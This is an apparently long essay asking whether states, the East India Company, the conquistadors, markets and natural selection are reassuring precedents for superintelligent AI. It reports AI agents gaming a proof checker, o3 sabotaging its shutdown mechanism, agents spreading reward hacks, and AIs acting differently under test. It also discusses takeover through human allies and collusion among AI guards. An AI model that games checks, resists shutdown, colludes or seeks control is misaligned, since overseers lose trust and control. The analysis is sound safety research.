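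Arbital goes further and accuses some people who make the comparison of a fallacy it calls "precedented therefore harmless". They reason that we already live with something similar, so the new thing must be safe too. The same reasoning would imply that a supernova is nothing to worry about because people have learned to live with hydrogen bombs, which also release energy by fusing atoms. Arbital also objects to calling corporations "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable.

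These are fair criticisms of anyone who concludes that superintelligent AI will be no worse than Amazon. They don't apply to Grace, who argued only that the usual reasons for expecting a catastrophe have gaps, which most of Arbital's article helps to fill.

The improved argument is about an AI that can outthink whole organizations at both strategy and engineering, works much faster than people, can improve itself and doesn't need anyone's cooperation. Corporations are not a counterexample to this argument. But the first three added properties give the AI more power without making any goal more dangerous than it was before. The fourth removes people who might have refused to cause harm, but doesn't give the AI a reason to cause it. The last difference on Arbital's own list is that the machine is "actually motivated to literally kill all opposition", which is true of a paperclip maximizer by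 definition but not of every possible AI.

The point about staff also counts against the phrase "regardless of its goals". If corporations have spared humanity partly because the people inside them want themselves and others to live, then what the minds inside a powerful system want matters a great deal. An AI that reliably wanted the same things would itself object to harming people. The repaired argument therefore applies only to a vastly superhuman AI whose makers failed to give it such values, and its defenders still have to show that the makers would fail.

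## States, markets and evolution as comparisons

A published reply to Grace's essay points out that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation. It argues that if we expect the most powerful AI systems to be the most dangerous, we should expect the same of human organizations, and so judge them by governments as well as corporations. Grace's objection works only if powerful human organizations have turned out tolerably, so a bad record for states would weaken it.

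Markets and natural selection outperform any individual at some things, and people have long lived with both. But the conquests of India, Mexico and Peru suggest that a small newcomer can overpower a much larger society.

### States

A modern state can call on millions of people, including more scientists and analysts than almost any company employs. List and Pettit's account of group agents covers states as well as firms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states try to preserve their relative power even when they have no desire to dominate, because no authority above them will protect them. That looks like instrumental convergence in agents that already exist. Democracies, monarchies and communist dictatorships have very different goals, yet nearly all of them keep armies. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, is one exception. Very few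 of the states that seek power have tried to conquer the world.

States have still killed an enormous number of people. *20th Century Democide*, a website by the political scientist R. J. Rummel, estimates that governments murdered 262 million people between 1900 and 1999, six times as many as died in combat. Rummel's total was 174 million until he added 38 million for the famine under Mao, which he had previously excluded, and 50 million for colonial rule. A third of the final figure therefore depends on two decisions about what counts as murder. But even the lower total is well above the 100 million deaths from tobacco in the same century, and governments intended many of the deaths in Rummel's count.

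Some states are much safer than others. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, counted 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries since 1820, and sorted countries, decade by decade, into four groups by income and four by democracy. Mass killings occurred in 4% of the decades in the richest and most democratic group, compared with 28% in the poorest and least democratic. Democracy alone didn't reliably lower the risk, and in the nineteenth century richer and more democratic countries were more likely to carry out massacres, mostly in their colonies, where the victims had no vote. So how a state treats its own citizens is a poor guide to how it will treat people who have no say in what it does.

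Governments also deserve credit for vaccination campaigns and for suppressing private violence. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* notes that Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* has many charts of falling homicide rates but none comparable for wars and atrocities, and warns that all such figures are very uncertain. Someone deciding whether to live under a government should weigh the good against the bad, but the risk of extinction depends more on the worst thing governments might do than on their average conduct.

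That is probably a nuclear war. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for military use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on missiles at high alert, nearly all Russian or American. The total is falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

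No company has a nuclear arsenal, partly because no government would allow it. The reply to Grace suggests that some corporations would keep one if they could. If so, corporations have behaved relatively well partly because stronger governments were watching them, and we can't assume that the strongest system in the world would behave as well.

The reply considers the record of governments ambiguous, and doesn't conclude that it proves the critics wrong. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever, though the reply says technology could plausibly change both. Ambiguous seems right for the argument as a whole, but the record is clearer about particular premises. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union before it could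 catch up. American leaders didn't launch any. Their stockpile was small, so we don't know whether they could have taken over the world, but they don't seem to have wanted to. This counts against the any-goal premise, because they had a large advantage and a reason to use it, but their other values outweighed that reason.

### The East India Company

Grace's objection depends on companies staying more or less under control, and the English East India Company is the obvious exception. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), later charters allowed it to raise its own forces and mint its own money. Even with these powers, it was no match for India's rulers for a long time. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which governed most of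 the subcontinent, and lost so badly that its envoys had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

Seventy years later the empire was breaking up. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city in January 1757 with the help of the Royal Navy. That June he met the nawab's army at Plassey with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. A deal Clive had made beforehand mattered more than the fighting. Bengal's leading bankers wanted the nawab gone, and one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to hold back his troops in return for the throne.

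In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to tax Bengal, which had ten million people, twice the population of England. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had an army of fifty thousand men. According to Salon (2019), that army eventually grew to twice the size of Britain's.

The East India Company wanted profit throughout, and conquest became a way of getting it. In 1689 the directors told their Bombay council that raising revenue mattered as much to them as trade. In 1765 Clive wrote, "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name," arguing that it was the only method left of securing the Company's riches and stability. So the Company's decades of fairly peaceful commerce were weak evidence about what it would do once it was strong enough to win. This is the best historical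 case for the premise that a vastly more capable agent would be dangerous whatever its goals, since an ordinary commercial goal led the Company to rule a subcontinent.

Drought started the Bengal famine of 1769–70, but the East India Company kept demanding its taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, reported that the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. *How the East India Company Invented the Modern Corporation* puts the deaths at perhaps a third of the region's population. That figure goes back to an estimate by Hastings, and some historians think it far too high.

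DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* exaggerates when it describes the East India Company as answerable only to its shareholders. The British state had granted the Company its monopoly and sent ships and troops to fight beside the Company's own. When war, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade left the Company short of money, Parliament provided £1.5 million and demanded more oversight in return. In 1784 Parliament forbade it to pursue schemes of conquest, but the Company fought two more wars against Mysore before the end of the century. A letter from London and its reply took ten months, so officials in India could start a war and make peace before the directors heard about it. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than its overseers could do even more before they found out.

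Common Dreams quotes the historian William Dalrymple's conclusion that "states can master corporations", because the British government took over the East India Company's territories in 1858. The takeover came 101 years after the Battle of Plassey and was a victory for Britain rather than for Indians, who didn't gain independence until 1947. The Company was under control in the sense that somebody could eventually stop it, but not in the sense that the people it ruled could. The second sense matters more for AI, because in the thought experiment everybody is at risk and there is no larger power to appeal to.

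The East India Company is a counterexample to the claim that corporations stay under control, but it always depended on people. It needed Indian soldiers, bankers and tax collectors as well as the British state, and it would have collapsed if enough of them had abandoned it at once.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

The Spanish conquests were much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. But Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that the conquistadors won even though their advantage wasn't very large. He was answering people who thought an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

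Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting, took him hostage and issued orders through him. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did, though he failed to take Aden.

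The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their guns were slow and their enemies often killed them. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practice dealing with unfamiliar peoples and the locals didn't. From this he infers that an AI might take over with technology and cunning better than everyone else's, "but not that much better".

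Many readers objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a force that the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the epidemic killed five to eight million people. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says that it killed Cuitláhuac, the Aztec ruler, and that smallpox reached the Inca Empire before the Spaniards did. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* attributes the fall of Tenochtitlan more to smallpox than to any Spanish strategy.

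Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had taken the emperor hostage before the epidemic began, that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. His point about the allies is weaker than it seems, because the Spaniards were mostly immune, and when allied chiefs died, Cortés could influence who replaced them. The empire in Peru had also just fought a civil war. Disease made both empires much easier targets than they would have been ten years earlier, though it doesn't fully explain the conquests.

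The native allies make a bigger difference to the story. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so about 99% of the attackers were native. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the conquest would have been impossible without native help, above all from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reports that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had a secondary role.

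The five hundred Spaniards were the smallest member of a large coalition that defeated an army of roughly its own size, yet they ended up in charge. Carballo's explanation is that their allies were used to wars in which the winning city collected tribute and left the losers to run their own affairs, whereas Spain meant to govern directly. By the time this was clear, more Spaniards had arrived. Epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 then killed another 7 to 17 million people, according to Acuna-Soto and colleagues. Researchers dispute how much of the overall population collapse was due to disease alone. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts the usual explanation, that native people had little resistance to European diseases, with one that also blames war, killings and the destruction of their way of life.

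In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo accepts that allies were essential and describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. On this view, an AI wouldn't need to fight humanity. Some people with AI advisers might defeat other people, and find at the end that the advisers were giving the orders. This is more plausible than a war of robots against everyone, but people would also have more chances to prevent it, because the AI would need many of them to trust it.

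Conquistadors failed more often than their fame suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out against the Spanish until 1697. Kokotajlo mentions expeditions that starved but argues that the Americas had no other great empires to conquer. Empires may have been easier to conquer because an invader who captured the ruler could use the existing chain of command. The Maya had no single ruler.

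The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so these conquests can't show what a large gap in intelligence would do. They do show that a side with very few resources of its own can sometimes end up ruling. That supports part of the decisiveness premise, but it is much weaker than the premise's claim, which holds "whatever resources they start with".

### Markets

Nobody knows enough to run an economy, and most governments don't try to. Prices do much of the coordinating. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarce. Its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it and mining companies look for more, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. They respond only to the price, which reflects what thousands of strangers know and want. A market is intelligent in the sense that it can solve allocation problems that no planner could.

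But a market has no goal of its own. It can look as though it has one, as when the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and supplies soon arrived by other routes, but bootleggers planned those routes. Resistance to shutting a market down also comes from people, such as the peasants and shopkeepers who stood to lose when the Soviet Union abolished most private trade. A market also can't pretend to be harmless for ten years while it waits for a better opportunity.

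That makes markets weak evidence about an agent that could. Their record isn't especially reassuring anyway, because prices respond to what people can pay rather than what they need. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants kept exporting grain while about a million people died.

In *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considers what keeps markets serving people. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its shareholders are saving for retirement and its customers drive their children to football. Then the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because they are more profitable. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If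 every company did the same, the economy could grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

Alexander sees a reason this might not happen. The first companies sold things to people, later ones sold things to those companies, and however long the chain becomes, there should be human customers at one end and human investors at the other. He suggests two ways this could go wrong by accident. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel could trade with each other forever. Or each link in a long chain might serve the next slightly badly. If each of a hundred links preserved 99% of what people wanted, only about 37% would be left.

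He mentions a small loop that occurred in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price a textbook on fly genetics. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a book from $100 to more than $20 million in 52 rounds. Neither program was designed to reach such a price, and the loop ended when a person noticed.

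Alexander didn't expect a fully automated economy, because he thought superintelligence would arrive first. His story is still a problem for anyone who finds markets comforting. Markets have been tolerable partly because people do the work, own the companies and buy the products, and AI could quickly change who does the work. The story is also a problem for the three premises, which are about a single agent with goals, because people could lose control of an economy without any such agent existing.

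### Natural selection

Natural selection has produced things that no engineer can match, such as the hummingbird, which refuels itself from flowers, repairs its own injuries and reproduces. Offspring vary, they inherit much of that variation, and those that survive and reproduce best pass on more of it. Over enough generations, this simple process builds eyes, wings and brains, though nothing in it represents an eye or aims at one.

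Evolution's lack of foresight shows in the bodies it produces. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. An engineer would reroute it, but natural selection only keeps changes that work at the time, so it can't go through a worse design to reach a better one.

Evolution is also usually slow. In a population of a million, a mutation that gives its carriers a 1% advantage for each copy needs almost 3,000 generations to spread from one individual to nearly everyone. That takes more than 70,000 years in people, but about six weeks in bacteria that divide every twenty minutes.

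Bacteria show that a large number of trials can make up for a lack of understanding in some contests. They know no chemistry, but they keep evolving resistance to drugs designed by skilled chemists, because there are so many of them and each is a new trial. Doctors found penicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus* in 1942, when very few patients had ever received the drug. Resistant infections directly killed about 1.27 million people in 2019. But no bacterium prepares for the next drug, hides its resistance until the hospital has run out of alternatives, or tries to stop the research. An opponent that did these things would be far more dangerous, so the long coexistence of people and bacteria is weak evidence about how we would fare against it.

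Natural selection is probably a poor example for critics who want to reassure, since more than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct. People who worry about AI sometimes use it to suggest that a process can shape a mind by rewarding one thing and end up with a mind that wants another. Selection favored human ancestors who left many descendants, but those descendants now use contraception. This comparison concerns how an AI might get the wrong goal and doesn't bear on whether the AI could defeat anyone.

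### The cases side by side

| System | Does it have goals? | Speed | Reliance on people | Worst harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes, though officials disagree about them | Human | Needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers | Tens of millions of deaths under one government |
| East India Company | Yes, mainly profit | Human, with months between London and India | Needed Indian soldiers and British backing | A famine that may have killed a third of Bengal |
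| Spanish conquerors | Yes | Human | Needed native allies | Conquest, and part of a population collapse |
| Markets | No | Prices can change in an instant, factories can't | Need workers, owners and buyers | Famines in which food went to those who could pay |
| Natural selection | No | Weeks for bacteria, millennia for people | None | The extinction of most species |
| The AI in the thought experiment | Yes | Thousands of times faster than people | None, once machines can do physical work | In dispute |

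None of the existing systems resembles the AI in all three respects. States come closest in power and purpose, but they can act only through people, who think at human speed. Natural selection has no plan, but it needs nobody's cooperation, and it is the only one of the five that has regularly wiped out whole species.

Humanity has survived many kinds of powerful system, but these cases are not independent pieces of evidence, so we can't simply add them up. If states, companies and conquerors all stopped short of destroying humanity because they needed people, their restraint has a single cause, and we can't infer from it how a system that doesn't need people would behave.

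### What survivors can observe

Humanity's survival, the basis for reassurance in all these comparisons, is the only outcome anyone could have observed. If the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had ended in a war that killed everyone, no one would be left to cite states as evidence of danger. People looking back will always find a history without human extinction, whether extinction was very unlikely or they were very lucky.

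How strongly our survival suggests that governments are harmless depends on what we are unsure about. Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets, half with harmless governments and half with governments that have a 90% chance of killing everyone. After a few centuries, 1,000 harmless planets and about 100 dangerous ones still have inhabitants. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she is on should be about 91% sure that it is a harmless one, so her survival is good evidence. Now suppose that all the planets are alike, and we don't know whether governments in general are harmless or dangerous. Some people will survive in either case, and none of their history books will record a government killing everyone, so they can't tell from their survival which is true.

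Philosophers disagree about whether survivors in the second situation should be reassured. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but Leslie argued that he should still suspect they missed on purpose. If Leslie is right, humanity's survival is some evidence that the systems we live with are not that dangerous.

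Even so, it would be modest evidence, because the record is short. Two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a nuclear war between them had been 1% each year since, they would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for all 77 years. At 2% a year, the chance would be 21%. So we can't tell from decades of peace whether an arrangement is safe or will probably fail within a century.

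Disasters that left someone to record them are better evidence. The first smallpox epidemic on Hispaniola, in 1507, wiped out whole tribes. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, although scientists still debate the cause. People outside these groups can know that such losses happen, and this record is much worse for the critics' case than the history of humanity as a whole.

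Other evidence of this kind favors the critics. Wars and plagues vary widely in size, so if ones that could kill everyone were common, we should expect survivors to have recorded many that killed half of humanity. Recorded history contains none. This is a good reason to think that ordinary wars and plagues rarely threaten the whole species. It is less useful for judging a danger that would probably kill either almost nobody or everybody, which is how MIRI thinks of a misaligned superintelligence.

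## What restrains existing powers, and whether it would restrain AI

We can identify why companies and governments have left people with some control, and ask whether the same reasons would apply to AI. Companies and governments need people to do their work, fight their wars, buy their products and pay their taxes. Their staff can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Rivals of similar strength oppose them, and courts can take a company's money or imprison its managers.

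### Institutions that need people

A government that depends on taxes does better when its people are healthy, educated and employed. The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. A government also needs soldiers and officials to carry out its decisions, and a company needs staff and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control, but people also have influence because institutions would stop working without them.

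Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources. Such a government can ignore its citizens more easily because it needs less from them. Norway is one exception. It was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs but very little say in politics. So a government that doesn't need its people may still treat them well, but they have less power to make it do so.

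Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make many institutions less dependent on people at once, without any AI seizing power. Suppose a company replaces half its staff with AI because AI is cheaper. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. The government then collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from workers, and it uses AI for policing and most of its paperwork. People can still vote, but officials now depend more on the companies that run the AI than on the public. People who lose out in the economy can normally use politics to put it right, but here they would be losing influence over both. Each decision could look sensible to whoever made it, and each AI could be doing what its owner asked.

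This argument doesn't depend on a smarter AI prevailing over people, or on nearly any goal being dangerous. It could also weaken Grace's comparison with corporations, which is reassuring because they have mostly left people in charge. If they did so because they needed people, AI could remove that need. Corporations would then be a poor guide to AI, and would become more dangerous themselves.

Needing people also gives rulers a reason not to kill them. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a book about protecting democracy from automation, gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population. This crippled the country's ability to fight, and Vietnam invaded and overthrew them. Fisher worries that such killing would not weaken a dictator with a fully automated economy and army. But the Khmer Rouge needed their people and killed them anyway, so the restraint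 was never very strong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Jedlička points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound before. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may likewise organize against it long before it can do so. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause serious conflict and send different countries in different directions.

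Public resistance is a good reason to doubt that people will quietly drift into powerlessness, but it doesn't always succeed. In 1812 the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who were smashing machines, and the machines stayed in use. Decades of protest against nuclear power were more successful in Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023. Timing matters because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. People who wait until AI can do their jobs will have lost one of their best means of resisting. They still have it because even one of the best public models does worse than a professional on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and people still have to build and repair the data centres.

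### Staff who can refuse

Soldiers often refuse to fire on their own people, and an official who doesn't dare to disobey may still leak a document. Fisher adds that the most capable people tend to avoid working for tyrants, so tyrants have to rely on helpers who are loyal but not very bright. A tyrant with AI could have helpers that were brilliant and completely obedient.

One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in September 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system signalled that American missiles were coming. Petrov judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. His job was only to report attacks, and his superiors would have chosen the response, so Fisher overstates his role in crediting him with refusing to launch nuclear weapons. Still, an AI in his place that passed on the warning would have left his superiors only a few minutes to decide whether to start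 a nuclear war.

Fisher worries mostly about human leaders whose AI obeys them, whereas the thought experiment is about an AI that doesn't. Reducing one danger can increase the other. An AI that never refuses an order is a perfect tool for a tyrant, while one that overrides people whenever it disagrees with them is already partly out of control. Developers could aim for an AI that refuses only by stopping work, like an employee who resigns. Such an AI would be little use to a tyrant, and refusing wouldn't give it much power unless a hospital or an electricity grid depended on it.

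Some AI agents already object to what other agents do. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems in mathematics. They had solved 37 after about an hour, when one agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the program checked the wording of each theorem but let agents redefine its symbols, so an agent could turn an unproven conjecture into something trivially true without changing a word. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fake proofs. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

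According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the fake proofs, warned the others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks. More agents objected than cheated, but the objectors couldn't enforce anything, so the cheating continued. Human whistleblowers can't enforce much either, and they succeed when a newspaper, a regulator or a court takes up what they say, which usually takes months. AI agents that object to wrongdoing may therefore protect people only if somebody reads their complaints within minutes, or if developers have let them stop the work themselves.

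### Rivals and the size of leads

If several AIs have about the same ability, one that tried to take control would have to defeat the others as well as humanity. Respondents to Mowshowitz's poll disputed this step more than any other. How well the others could resist would depend on how far behind they were.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead in AI would let anyone dominate the world. They are responding to people who want the United States to build human-level AI before China does because they believe the winner could overpower everyone else. If successive levels of AI ability were numbered, an AI at level 30 might overwhelm opponents who have level 15, but not necessarily opponents who have level 29. Military strength may also depend mainly on having many weapons, which take time to build.

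Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect leads in AI to stay small. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a follower can train its AI on the answers that the leader's AI gives. Spies could also steal the leading model. They report that AI companies are probably at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced states. And a country that expected a rival to dominate it might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

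Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not call any of these reasons conclusive. Security could improve, and AI could begin to improve itself so quickly that a small lead became a large one. Suppose AI ability rises by one level a month and the leader is three levels ahead. If the leader's AI then speeds up its own progress to one level a day, the lead will reach 15 levels in less than two weeks.

They answer that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate the others. That should worry a government that hopes to win a race. But it doesn't make the thought experiment less worrying, because the danger there is that the AI ends up in charge.

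Theft is also a poor safeguard against a misaligned AI. A country that steals its rival's model gets whatever goals the model has. If the original would turn against people when it had the chance, the copy probably would too. The two countries would then have the same dangerous AI, rather than two AIs that could keep each other in check.

Even real rivalry may protect only the rivals. In the late nineteenth century no European power could dominate the others, but by 1914 European powers had divided about nine-tenths of Africa among themselves. Rivalry between AIs would help people if some AIs worked for people or needed them as allies. Otherwise the AIs might lose less by dividing the world than by fighting over it.

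### Whether AIs would side with one another

Copies of a single model have an obvious reason to cooperate, since they may all have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies as well as themselves. The evidence is weak, because being told they would never run again might have changed the models' behavior whether or not they cared about copies.

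AIs might also join in wrongdoing because they see others doing it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. In the basic task, agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. They could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or they could cheat by writing code that passed it, which the instructions forbade. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected.

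Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to stop others from copying it, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. If one sentence can matter that much, the percentages may be very different in other settings.

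Copying a cheat is also very different from forming an alliance. Each agent copied a trick that helped with its own task, and none had to take a risk for another AI, whereas an AI that joined a rebellion would risk a great deal for a shared aim. The DeepMind agents were also divided, and many tried to expose the cheats. There is still little evidence beyond experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is unclear how strongly misbehavior spreads, because the agents that found others' advice on cheating were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

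The experiments do count against treating a group of AIs as independent safeguards. Suppose five AIs guard something important, and each has a 10% chance of going along with a plot. If they decide independently, all five will go along only once in 100,000 cases. If the other four always copy the first one to go along, all five will do so in 41% of cases. Real agents fall somewhere in between, but Vaid's results suggest that the first figure could be far too low.

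### Law for agents that are not people

Companies mostly obey the law because they have something to lose. Today's AI agents own nothing, and nobody can send one to prison. *From Slaves to Synths?* therefore argues against making AIs legal persons for now. If a self-driving car were legally responsible for a crash, its manufacturer could tell the victims to sue the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car had no money. Engineers could also design a system to act on its own and then disclaim responsibility for what it did.

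One answer is to have AI agents act through a company that would pay for any harm out of its own assets. Arbel and colleagues propose a corporate form for this, the A-corp, with human owners and AI managers. They also want it to solve the problem of identifying which AI did what. In their example of the problem, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up its owner's internet connection, and consults AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the system has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

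Under the proposal, an AI could make a contract or spend an A-corp's money only by presenting the A-corp's digital certificate, which would be traceable to a human owner. An AI manager would have to share the certificate carefully, because an AI with other goals could waste the money or break the law at the A-corp's expense. A-corps that trusted the wrong AIs would go broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents, so a court could deter them without working out how many AIs each contained.

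But an A-corp with little money would still have little to lose. Suppose it owns $10,000 and can earn another $5,000 by doing something that has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the A-corp can lose at most $15,000, so its expected loss is $1,500, less than the $5,000 it would earn. *From Slaves to Synths?* suggests requiring financial security for potential harms. If the A-corp had to insure itself for the full $1 million, the premium would be far more than the $5,000 it hoped to earn.

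The threat of losing money also works only if the money helps the AI achieve its goals. Arbel and colleagues admit that a human owner whose goals differed from the AI's might take all the profits and close the A-corp down. They suggest that owners might choose to pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting the AIs use some of the assets for their own purposes. This would give the AIs more to lose, but it would also give them more power.

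Arbel and colleagues consider whether successful A-corps would gradually disempower people. They reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries or limit their size. This assumes that voters keep their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A government that got most of its revenue from A-corps might be as reluctant to offend them as an oil state is to offend the oil industry.

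In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) doubts that laws made for people can govern agents that are far faster and more numerous. Courts ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, or whether the accused had a guilty mind. Billions of AI agents could make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together, so a court would have no single decision to punish. Elections may also be too slow. Fisher calculates that if AI made society change ten times faster, a president's four-year term would span as much change as forty years do now.

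Kolt also questions whether punishment would work. Developers may not want to build AIs that a court can easily shut down, and people may be unable to disable an AI more capable than themselves. Even if they could, the threat might not deter an AI whose motives are unlike ours. Kolt concedes that the law has dealt with superhuman entities before, namely corporations and governments, but calls its record mixed. The East India Company's directors found that their rules did little good because news of violations took months to reach them.

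Governments could use AI to police AI, which would help enforcement keep up. But the AIs doing the policing would have to not side with the AIs they police. Kolt warns that such a system could also catch every minor offence that people commit, making it impossible to resist an unjust law. AIs are also starting to help write laws, as one did for a Brazilian city in 2023. An AI that influenced the rules governing it could make them more lenient, much as companies lobby for weaker regulation.

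Kolt considers another approach, drawn from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart held that in a healthy legal system people treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, and don't just weigh the chance of punishment. An AI that did the same would obey the law even if no court could punish it, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Nobody yet knows how to build such an AI reliably. Testing whether an AI treats the law this way would also be difficult, because AI systems often detect tests and behave differently during them.
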